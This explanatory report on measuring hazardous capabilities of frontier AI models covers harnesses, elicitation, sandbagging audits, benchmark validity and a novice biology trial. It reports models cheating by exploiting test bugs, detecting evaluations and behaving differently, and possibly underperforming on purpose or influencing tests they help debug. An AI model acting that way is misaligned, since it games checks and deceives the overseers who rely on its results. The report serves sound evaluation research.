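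ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a minimal interface that is the same for every company's models. Both sides have a point, because they are answering different questions. Comparing Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol under equal conditions means comparing 62.7% with 7.8%, a gap of 55 percentage points. Many news reports instead compared 99.9% with 7.8%, mistakenly widening the gap to 92 points. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that its own coverage made this mistake. Even the fair comparison has a weakness, since equal conditions can hurt some models more than others. OpenAI trains its models to rely on their earlier reasoning, so a harness that discards it may hurt them more than most.

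Someone who wants to know what Astra's users can achieve needs the 99.9% figure. A developer who wants to rule out a capability also needs it, because an attacker would choose the better harness. The games are harmless, but the same gap could appear in a hacking test. A developer with a limit of 80% would then consider the model safe on one harness and dangerous on the other.

Even the best available harness may not bring out everything a model can do. Strands Agents claims that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the Strands software, compared with 30.16% officially. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and readers would need to know that both scores came from the same games. But if the claim is correct, the official score was a poor measure of what a determined user could get from the model.

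Comparisons with people also depend on test conditions. ARC Prize tested Astra in a third harness that let it write and run code. ARC Prize cautions that its human testers had no such tools, so that result measures the model and its tools together.

### Safeguards, budgets and attempts

Evaluators must decide whether to test a model with its safeguards on. If a model with safeguards fails a hacking task, it may simply have refused. Evaluators who want to measure the model's capabilities therefore often use a version that rarely refuses. Those who want to know what an ordinary customer could do with it need the public version, and should record any attempts to get past its safeguards.

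The AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in a simulated company network. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the model lacked the public version's guardrails and broke into the network in all 12 attempts. This shows what could happen if someone defeated the safeguards, but not how hard it would be to defeat them.

The same test shows that results can depend on the budget. The fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50, but the median run took about 15 hours and cost $168. If the institute had stopped every run after ten hours, the model would have failed at least half of them. The institute calls its results a minimum estimate of what the model can do.

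Evaluators can also divide the same total running time in different ways. According to a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind reported testing Gemini 2.5 Pro on machine-learning research with either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours, both about 32 hours in total. Many short runs favour a model that sometimes finds a good idea quickly, while fewer, longer runs favour one that keeps improving its work.

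The number of attempts can change a score just as much. Evaluators often report pass@*k*, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. OpenAI used 12 attempts for GPT-5's capture-the-flag challenges. If a model has a 5% chance of solving each task on any one attempt, and the attempts are independent, its expected pass@12 is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. A second model that always solves 5% of the tasks and never solves the others scores 5% on both single attempts and pass@12. An attacker who can try repeatedly without getting caught would do much better with the first model. If one failed attempt would expose the attacker, the single-attempt score is more relevant.

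A model's answers can vary even when evaluators fix every setting they control. The International Network points out that this can happen at a temperature of zero, which is supposed to remove randomness, because of how the provider running the model groups requests. It also asks evaluators to record which provider they used, since two providers may run the same model with different limits on text length.

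### Elicitation as an experiment

Elicitation is a search for the prompts, tools and settings that bring out a model's abilities, and a developer can't try every possible one. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers requires companies that sign it to use methods that are at least state of the art and that match both the model's expected use and the abilities of people who might misuse it. The Future of Life Institute compared what eight developers had reported about their elicitation for models released in 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each described several methods, such as extra computing power, better tools and repeated attempts, although OpenAI didn't specify which tests it had used some of them in. The institute found no mention of any such methods for most of the other five developers.

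A list of methods doesn't show how well they worked. The International Network therefore treats elicitation as an experiment, with three separate sets of tasks:

- Evaluators use an exploratory set of about two to five tasks to try things by hand and see how the model behaves.
- They use a tuning set, typically 70% to 80% of the tasks, to compare prompts, tools and settings.
- They keep a final set, typically 20% to 30%, for the score they report, and don't look at it until they have finished tuning.

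The International Network calls tuning on the final tasks one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Suppose evaluators try 20 prompts on 50 tasks, and the model has a 30% chance of solving any task with any of the prompts. The best of the 20 prompts will score about 42% on average, purely by luck, and reporting that score would overstate the model's ability by about 12 percentage points. If the evaluators run that prompt on new tasks, the expected score falls back to 30%.

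How much evaluators overestimate a capability depends on how many prompts they try. This matters even for hazardous capabilities, where an overestimate may seem like the safer mistake. If evaluators try 20 prompts on one model and two on the next, the second may look less dangerous only because they tried fewer prompts on it.

Contestants in ARC Prize's own competition ran into a similar problem. ARC Prize (2026) reports that one successful entrant found that scores on the public games did not reliably predict leaderboard scores. The entrant's best leaderboard run used a profile that switched off all the program's extra machinery.

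But splitting the tasks makes the final score less precise. A developer with 50 challenges might use 3 for exploration, 35 for tuning and 12 for the final score. If the model captures 2 of the 12 final flags, the 95% interval runs from roughly 5% to 45%. The International Network says the percentages are only a rule of thumb and the number of tasks in each set is what matters. The developer could therefore write more tasks and put most of them in the final set. Closely related tasks should all go into the same set, or the evaluators will in effect have tuned on some of the final tasks.

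Separate sets protect against exaggerated scores, but they can't show that the evaluators found the best method. A simple check is to plot the tuning score against effort. If the score is still rising when the evaluators run out of time, the final score is not the model's limit. If it has levelled off, the evaluators may have reached that limit or just run out of ideas.

### Models with a known hidden ability

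Researchers can test elicitation methods by deliberately hiding an ability in a model. For example, they can take a model that solves 70% of a set of tasks and train it to answer like a weaker model that solves only 20%, unless the prompt contains a secret password. Other researchers, who don't have the password, then try to bring out the full ability. Raising the score to 25% with better prompts would recover a tenth of the hidden 50 points, and raising it to 65% with further training would recover nine tenths.

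This is a known-answer check like those for graders, but it needs a control. Further training can teach a model something new as well as reveal what it already knew. The researchers should therefore apply the same training to a model that really is weak. If that model improves from 20% to 40%, an increase in the other model's score doesn't prove that the other model was hiding anything.

The best-known early results are now mainly of historical interest. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) found that training on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover the hidden ability in full. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers, often worked even without demonstrations. But they used small models with a simple lock, and they knew the lock was there.

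*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which one team prepared five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team had to identify them. The second team could not do so reliably. Testing the models from the outside failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Training on a single correct demonstration brought out the full ability of the underperforming models, but it sometimes also improved models that had not been underperforming.

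Training recovered the ability even when nobody could tell which models were hiding it. This is fairly encouraging for a developer who only needs to know how capable a model is, but less so for anyone who wants to know whether a model underperforms on purpose. These methods might also work less well on a model that learned to hide an ability during its ordinary training than on one that researchers locked.

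### Scoring runs in which the model cheated

Models can also score too high by getting round a test. METR had reported in June 2025 that leading models were cheating on its tasks. A year later, the problem made one of its estimates almost unusable. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested on the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. The estimate depended on what METR did with those runs:

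| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

In an example with invented numbers, a model makes 20 attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It cheats in 10 attempts, and of the other 10, it solves 4 and fails 6. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if the attempts with cheating are excluded, and 70% if cheating counts as success. On METR's curve with a slope of 1, those rates correspond to horizons of 4, 11 and 37 hours.

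The standard rule of counting cheating runs as failures makes sense because a model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task. But the rule can make a model look weaker than it is, because the model may have cheated on tasks it could have solved honestly. GPT-5.6 Sol's estimate of 11.3 hours was suspiciously low. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that this is roughly the same as the estimate for the older Claude Opus 4.6.

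Discarding the runs where the model cheated avoids both assumptions, but it works only if the model would have done about as well on those tasks as on the others. That is unlikely if it cheats mostly when a task is hard. Discarding the runs also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, which explains the upper limit of 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

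A model that passes a 16-hour task in five minutes by exploiting a flaw in the test environment has not shown that it could do 16 hours of work, and most real work doesn't come with a grader it could exploit in the same way. There is an argument for counting such runs as successes, since finding a flaw takes skill and an attacker wouldn't care whether the model followed the rules, but that skill has little to do with the task's length.

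In the invented example, the honest success rate is between 20% and 70%, because without cheating the model might have solved anywhere from none to all of the 10 tasks it cheated on. Evaluators who report both ends show how uncertain their estimate is. The range also assumes that they detected the cheating correctly. A run with undetected cheating counts as an honest success, so the lower end could be too high.

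METR did not consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. The figures depend on the choice of rule, and METR noted that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. The two higher figures are also far beyond the range its tasks can measure.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. These are reasonable evidence against a sudden jump, but METR's own measurement contributed little to the conclusion, and the trend can't show whether a particular model departs from it. Repairing the flawed tasks and running them again would help more than any scoring rule.

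### Recognising a test

Whether a model cheats can depend on whether it thinks it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to use a forbidden shortcut and added one sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative, and it comes from a single task chosen because it seemed likely to show a difference. The experimental design is still useful because it changes only what the model is told about the test.

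Evaluation awareness doesn't always make a model behave better. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a November study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, which OpenAI cites. They tested whether six models respect warnings, then compared the results with the models' behaviour in similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10 to 37 percentage points.

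The models' written reasoning suggests why. They mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of the test runs, but in only 5% to 24% of the real ones. They succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 23% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, perhaps because they took the warning for a trick. So what a model thinks the evaluators want may matter more than whether it recognises the test. Hsu and Arnesen acknowledge that they matched tests to real cases only approximately. The scenarios in which models guessed correctly may also have been easier in other ways.

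OpenAI says that each generation of its models recognises tests more easily, from clues such as inconsistent replies from simulated tools or obstacles that look contrived. A test that seemed realistic to one model may therefore look artificial to the next. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found that the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also recognise tests.

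Evaluators can also look for awareness of being tested in a model's internal activity. At Anthropic, an investigator examines this activity and a judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the activity links awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's behaviour tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that score, up from 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The objection is fair, because readers can't correct a result for an effect whose size and direction they don't know.

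### Deliberate underperformance, and what silence proves

Most of this evidence comes from tests of behaviour rather than capability. A model's awareness of being tested affects capability estimates mainly if the model then underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) warns that capable models may do this and describes automated monitors for detecting it. Anthropic's 2026 risk report, as summarised in Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, suggests that a model might hide a dangerous ability to improve its chances of deployment or to reduce the monitoring it faces. People could also instruct a model to underperform.

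The clearest evidence that a model is failing a test on purpose would be a plan to fail that the model wrote down. A score far below chance is also evidence. On 100 questions with four possible answers each, a model that guesses should get about 25 right. A model that gets only 10 right probably knows many of the answers and is avoiding them, because guessing would produce such a low score less than once in a thousand tries. But a more careful model would aim for 25, and evaluators could not distinguish it by score from a model that doesn't know the answers.

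Evaluators can also compare dangerous tasks with harmless ones that need similar skills, or a finished model with earlier versions from the same training run. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, for example, thezvi reports that some biology results in OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra and its sister model were slightly worse than before, and worries about sandbagging. The drop alone is weak evidence of sandbagging, because chance or extra refusals could also explain it. But it would be a good reason to read the failed runs and try training the model on similar tasks.

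If a model's reasoning shows no sign that it is aware of being tested or is underperforming, that is only weak evidence that it isn't. When the AI Security Institute tested Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, the model was less likely than its predecessor to mention that it was being tested, but better at identifying tests when asked. The International Network warns that a model may recognise a test without saying so, and says that measuring this is an open research problem.

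If a model doesn't mention that it is being tested, the strength of this evidence that it is unaware depends on how often aware models mention the test. Suppose evaluators think there is a 50% chance that a model recognises a test, and a model that doesn't recognise it never mentions it. Silence then lowers the probability of awareness to 17% if aware models mention the test 80% of the time, but only to 47% if they mention it 10% of the time. Developers can make silence less informative by training models not to write such remarks, because this may remove the remarks without removing the awareness.

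METR applied similar reasoning to GPT-5.6 Sol. It found the model's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also have noticed something worse. If future models misbehave much less, METR might become more worried, because the models may have learned to avoid detection. Whether less misbehaviour would be good news depends on how the developer achieved it. METR credits OpenAI with not training against the model's written reasoning and with monitoring the model's use inside the company. An outside evaluator can't confirm either from test results alone.

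Anthropic looked for underperformance by Claude Opus 4.6 in tests of dangerous capabilities. Another model graded 1,000 transcripts from the tests, and researchers checked the suspicious ones. They found no clear case, but Anthropic warned that this kind of check could easily miss subtle underperformance if Claude didn't write about it.

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that studies deception by AI models, did not give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. The model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo would have needed more time to find out what its good behaviour meant. If Apollo had given a favourable assessment, it would have claimed more than it knew. When a model often mentions being tested during a capability test, the developer can still report what the model managed to do. But the developer can't use the model's failures to rule out a dangerous ability unless it has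 also tried to bring that ability out through training.

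## Validation: whether a score supports a claim about hazard

If the tasks are sound, the statistics are correct and the model performed as well as it could, a developer's score is accurate, but the developer may still learn little from it about how much harm the model could help someone do. Validation tests whether the score supports a claim about that harm, and AI researchers often do it poorly. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from the research literature. About half of the articles discussed whether their benchmark was valid, but nearly all of the articles had a weakness in at least one area. Researchers often did not define the ability they wanted to measure, or chose a definition that others dispute.

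### Three kinds of validity

Psychologists have been testing human intelligence for over a century, and they distinguish several kinds of validity. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, apply these to AI. Three of them matter most for a test of hazard:

- A test has construct validity if it measures the quality that evaluators want to measure. A construct is an abstract quality, such as laboratory skill, that nobody can measure directly.
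- It has external validity if its results also hold in other settings, for example with different users or differently worded questions.
- It has predictive validity if its scores predict a later outcome, such as what a person manages to do with the model's help.

The Virology Capabilities Test shows how a benchmark can do well on one of these and badly on another. Virologists wrote and reviewed its questions, which concern laboratory methods and failed experiments. Each question lists 4 to 10 statements, and the test-taker must pick all the correct ones. Someone who tossed a coin for each statement would have a 1 in 16 chance of getting a question with 4 statements right, and a 1 in 1,024 chance with 10 statements.

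A model's high score on the test could come from recall rather than laboratory skill. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices who could search the internet but not use language models scored only 5%, while experts scored 22%. The answers are therefore hard to look up, but a model may have been trained on sources that a novice would never find. Evaluators could check for recall by changing a detail in each question so that the published answer no longer applies.

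The virology test involves no laboratory work. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a new language model, describes the test as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge rather than of the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. Beam's developer also left out the 172 of 279 questions that need images, so the model's score covers even less of what people in a laboratory have to judge by eye, such as whether cells look healthy. The test has fairly good construct validity as a measure of practical virology knowledge, but little as a measure of laboratory skill.

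External validity is also doubtful, because models often score higher alone than novices do when using them. On a similar test of molecular biology, Zhang and colleagues report scores of 49% for language models alone and 25% for novices using them. On LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark, the scores were 61% and 42%. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the novices scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. Evaluators therefore can't apply a fixed discount to a model's own score to estimate what its users could achieve.

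Predictive validity is the hardest kind to establish. Evaluators would have to give people models with different scores and see whether those with higher-scoring models achieve more in the laboratory. A single trial provides only one point on the curve relating scores to laboratory results. Repeating the benchmark doesn't help, because, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out, a benchmark can give the same score every time and still miss much of the ability in question.

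### From failing a test to posing no danger

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, set out the assumptions that a developer makes when it rules out a danger because of a low score. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. In simplified form, the argument has four premises:

1. Evaluators have identified all the relevant ways in which the model could cause serious harm.
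2. The test tasks stand for abilities that the harm requires, so a model that fails the tasks can't cause it.
3. The evaluators brought out as much of the model's ability as a misuser could.
4. Dangerous abilities appear only after weaker ones that the tests would detect.

A developer needs the premise about weaker abilities to assume that the next model, or one still in training, is safe between tests, but not if it is judging only a finished model.

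If a release committee is 90% confident in each of the four premises, given that the earlier ones hold, its confidence in all four is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. The remaining 34% is the chance that the low score gives no assurance at all, not the chance that the model is dangerous.

Barnett and Thiergart judge the premises differently for people who misuse a model and for a model that causes harm on its own:

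| Premise | Can developers justify it for misuse? | Can they justify it for a model acting on its own? |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators identified the threats | Perhaps, with enough expert help | Much harder |
| The tasks stand for the needed abilities | Potentially, if evaluators understand the threats as well as attackers do | Unclear how |
| Elicitation was sufficient | Perhaps, with access that attackers lack | Unclear how |
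| Weaker abilities appear first | Not rigorously at present | Not rigorously at present |

Evaluators can test only for dangers they have thought of. A language model also trained on genetic data, for instance, might identify biological threats that people miss. To test for misuse by amateurs, evaluators may need to think only of what an amateur would think of. This approach is less plausible for states, whose abilities are secret. Any misuser can also ask the model for ideas, so evaluators should ask it too, with its safeguards off, before they settle on a list of threats.

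The premise about tasks fails if there is another route to the same harm. A model that can't find flaws in software might still get an attacker into a company by writing convincing messages to its staff. Evaluators can test several routes, or look for a step that every route requires and set a task easier than that step. A model that fails the easier task would probably fail the real step too. Both methods are weaker for a model acting on its own, because it might find a route that no person would take.

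Barnett and Thiergart give an example of the effect of elicitation in a companion paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024). On one benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a common type of memory error. With a better harness, it exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them in several. But evaluators worried about misuse only have to be better at elicitation than the misusers. They can use versions without safety training and train the model further on the dangerous task, which ordinary customers can't do. They lose this advantage if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) or someone steals them.

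Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can show the least a model can do but never the most. They are right about narrow failures, because a model that only just fails each part of a dangerous task might succeed after seeing a few examples in its prompt. But their conclusion seems too strong when a model fails by a wide margin. If it fails at tasks far easier than the dangerous one after months of serious elicitation, this is good evidence that an amateur couldn't get it to do the dangerous one. They accept something close to this when they say that tests for misuse could work in principle, although they think current tests fall short.

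A weaker ability can warn developers of a dangerous one only if it appears first. A single improvement in training could produce both together, and a new elicitation method could unlock both at once. Even if the weaker ability does appear first, the dangerous one may follow before the next test. Suppose a dangerous ability appears at twice the training compute of its warning sign, and a developer repeats its tests each time compute has grown fourfold. On average, the developer would detect only half of such warning signs before the dangerous ability appeared.

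More frequent tests would help when warning time is short, and some abilities come in a predictable order. Barnett and Thiergart expect, for example, that a model will be able to write basic programs before it can hide a back door in complicated ones. A developer can also protect the public by testing the finished model before release. But that test offers no protection while the model is still in training or already in use inside the company, and this period matters most if the worry is that the model itself will cause harm.

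Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and justify these assumptions, let outside experts review them, and halt development if the justifications are inadequate. Taken literally, this rule would already halt the development of models near a dangerous level, because Barnett and Thiergart say nobody can yet justify all of the assumptions. People who think this goes too far could still support requiring developers to publish the assumptions, so that a release committee can see which ones need more evidence.

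### A trial in a real laboratory

Developers of leading models can no longer argue that their models pose little hazard because they fail tests of virology knowledge. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the best model outscored 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. A developer of such a model would have to argue that it is of little use to an attacker despite its score, which requires evidence of what people do with a model in a laboratory.

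*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public experiment of this kind. The researchers randomly divided 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, into two groups. The 76 people in one group could search the internet, and the 77 in the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous requests.

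For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks. They knew the goal of each task but received no instructions, and they had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Three tasks formed the core sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

Four people with language models (5.2%) and five with internet only (6.6%) completed the core sequence. The models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 69% of people with them succeeded, compared with 55% of the others. Even that difference was not quite statistically significant. People with language models also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

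Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that language models make success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are compatible with language models reducing success by about a quarter or more than doubling it. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance.

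The trial can't show that the models made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without language models and 40% with them. At the much lower rates they observed, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds, from 6.6% to about 12%, only 36% of the time. The trial does show that few novices of this kind finish the sequence. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of those with language models would succeed, but the upper end of the 95% interval for the actual rate is only about 13%.

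The gains on written tests were much larger. Zhang and colleagues gave novices many of the same models and found that the novices' scores on the Virology Capabilities Test rose from 5% to 28%. Across all their benchmarks, they report that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate, but this figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, or about 3.5 times, which is fairer to compare with the 1.4 from the laboratory. The comparison is still rough because the tasks differed and only ten people answered the written questions.

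Hong and colleagues suggest two explanations for the contrast. First, experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. In the DNA task, for example, the models often produced incorrect sequences, and participants with access to the models asked for materials sooner than the others but chose the right ones no more often. Second, the participants may have used the models badly. About 40% of those with access never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. However, those who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, possibly because watching someone work with cells teaches more than reading about it.

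A high score on a biology benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model gives novices practical laboratory ability. The trial tested only models with high scores, so it does not show that a model with a low score is harmless.

A developer also can't use the trial to clear a model released in late 2026. Participants did most of the work with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. Newer models make fewer mistakes, and people are getting more practice at using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. A determined attacker might also have more than eight weeks, some training, or better tools. But the trial was easier than reality in one respect, because participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project.

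### Benchmarks and real software work

Comparing a benchmark with real work is easier in software. On SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark that OpenAI audited, a fix counts as correct if it passes the tests. In real projects, a developer proposes a fix in a pull request (PR), and the maintainers decide whether to merge it into the software. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 fixes by AI models without knowing who had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that had passed the tests.

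Maintainers are also inconsistent graders, so METR had them review 47 human fixes that their projects had already accepted, and they approved only 68%. METR divides each model's approval rate by 0.68 to adjust for this, which raises a 30% rate to 44%. The adjusted rates were still, on average, 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores.

METR counted every fix that failed the tests as one that maintainers would reject. In a small check of 27 tasks, it found only one where the tests had rejected a valid fix. OpenAI's audit of the harder tasks found many more overly strict tests, so the real gap between test pass rates and maintainer acceptance rates may be somewhat smaller. METR doesn't claim that the models are incapable of writing acceptable fixes, because they had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would revise a fix after a review. The newest model in the study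 was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

How far a benchmark overstates a model's real ability depends on what counts as success for the person using the model. In this study, maintainers rejected some fixes because the code was untidy or ignored the project's conventions, which wouldn't matter to an attacker. Other fixes didn't solve the problem or broke something else, and similar faults would probably make an attack fail too. The study therefore doesn't justify subtracting 24 points from a hacking score.

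Results can also transfer poorly from one kind of work to another. METR found that time horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. A model with a four-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of about two to six minutes on these visual tasks. One likely reason that benchmarks overestimate ability at real work is that developers can train models on any task that a program can grade, which includes most benchmark tasks but excludes much real work.

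### Average success and reliable success

An average score also hides whether a model succeeds at the same tasks every time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this by running each task several times. If *p* is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, its consistency on that task is:

consistency = (2*p* − 1)²

Consistency is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails on a task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Suppose one agent always passes seven tasks out of ten and always fails the other three, while a second has a 70% chance of passing each of the ten. Both score 70% on average, but the first has a consistency of 1 and the second has a consistency of 0.4², or 0.16. A company could keep the first agent away from the three tasks it fails, but this wouldn't work for the second, which could fail any of the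 ten.

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and the 26 airline tasks in τ-bench left after others removed the faulty ones. Their measure of reliability combined consistency with robustness (how well an agent copes with changed conditions) and predictability (how well its stated confidence matches its success). Over 24 months, reliability improved only a little, and much less than accuracy. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and very small on GAIA.

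Most models handled simulated technical faults well, but many failed when someone reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. Newer models estimated their overall success rate more accurately, but on GAIA they had not become noticeably better at identifying which of their answers were wrong.

These findings come from two benchmarks with one harness each, and other researchers might define or combine the measures differently. The findings still matter for claims about hazard, because the effect of unreliability depends on the risk. It may not stop an attacker who can keep trying, but if an agent manages a company's database without supervision, one bad failure may cause serious harm. Rabanser and colleagues therefore report safety violations separately, because including them in an average could hide rare disasters.

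### Matching the claim to the evidence

Evaluators can validate a tool only for a specific claim. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers based on the work of Salaudeen and colleagues, therefore recommends first identifying the exact claim, then asking what the developer tested and whether the test matches the claim. For example, accuracy in arithmetic supports the claim that a model can serve as a calculator, but not the claim that it is intelligent.

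It helps to decide whether the claim concerns a construct or something that evaluators can measure directly, which Salaudeen and colleagues call a criterion. The share of virology questions a person answers correctly is a criterion, and the ability to misuse virology is a construct. The further the claim is from the measurement, the more additional evidence it needs. Zhang and colleagues' result on the Virology Capabilities Test, where novices scored 28% with language models and 5% without, supports some claims much better than others:

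| Claim | Does the result support it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 models helped novices answer these questions | Yes | The study compared this directly, though with few people |
| Novices with these models answer such questions better than experts | Partly | Experts scored 22%, but had only 15 to 30 minutes per question |
| Novices with these models understand virology | Weakly | They may have copied answers they couldn't explain |
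| Novices with these models can carry out laboratory procedures | No | Nobody did any laboratory work |
| These models would help a trained team build a weapon | No | The participants were novices, and the questions exclude explicitly hazardous material |

The resources available to the comparison group also matter. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, all participants received the scientific paper describing the central method. Those with language models scored 53% and those without scored 58%, a difference that could be due to chance. A claim that a model "helps novices" is therefore incomplete without a description of the resources the novices would otherwise have had.

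A release committee needs a broad conclusion about real harm, but it can state that conclusion precisely enough to test. A developer could claim, for instance, that eight weeks with its model make an untrained person at most twice as likely to succeed at a typical laboratory task as eight weeks with the internet. Hong and colleagues' trial would not support this claim even for mid-2025 models, because its interval extends to 2.62. It would support a limit of three times, if one accepts their statistical model. The committee could then discuss whether a threefold increase is tolerable and whether the result still applies to newer models.

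The claim should also state how people will use the model. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers from the same group as Rabanser, points out that an agent with 90% accuracy may be suitable if a person checks its work but inadequate if nobody does. A developer that validates its tool for a supervised assistant has to validate it again before using the same score to justify letting the agent work alone.

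## Rapid estimation under time pressure

Validating a tool for a new claim can take months. The laboratory trial described above took its participants eight weeks, not counting preparation and analysis. Evaluators often have much less time between receiving a model and its release, so they have to decide which parts of the work to shorten and what they can still claim.

### How much time evaluators get

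In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. The newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* says testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, and that one current tester called this reckless. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) gives the same account. All three articles relay one newspaper report with unnamed sources, so they count as one piece of evidence. Faster, more automated tests could explain part of the drop, but automation doesn't shorten expert red-teaming or studies with human participants by nearly that much.

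Developers who sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) promise their evaluators enough time to design, debug, run and analyse the tests. The code gives at least 20 business days as an example of what suits most risks and methods, and it applies the same standard to outside evaluators.

Releases in 2026 left little room for four weeks of testing. Anthropic published four system cards about five weeks apart on average, starting with Claude Opus 4.6 in early February, followed by Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, and ending with Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May. A company can test two models at once only if it has enough evaluators and computing power for both. Outside evaluators can also run short of time, which was part of the reason Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6.

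### Claude Opus 4.6 and its own tests

Anthropic reports in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 that, under time pressure, its staff used the model extensively through the programming tool Claude Code to debug the software that was testing it, analyse the results and fix problems. The company acknowledges that a model with harmful goals of its own could use such access to influence how its capabilities are measured. It also warns that teams in a hurry may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

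Anthropic thinks the risk was not significant because it considers models trained with its current methods unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of their own, and because it found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. It says it is monitoring the risk and developing ways to reduce it.

Critics objected that this reasoning is circular, because the evidence that the model has no harmful goals comes partly from tests the model helped repair. They also pointed out that Anthropic described no specific countermeasure. The circularity objection is fair for the evidence about Opus 4.6 itself. It is weaker against Anthropic's general view of its training methods, which also draws on earlier models, and against the results of outside testers who used their own software. But reassuring results from tests the model helped repair can't settle the matter, because tampering would also produce reassuring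 results.

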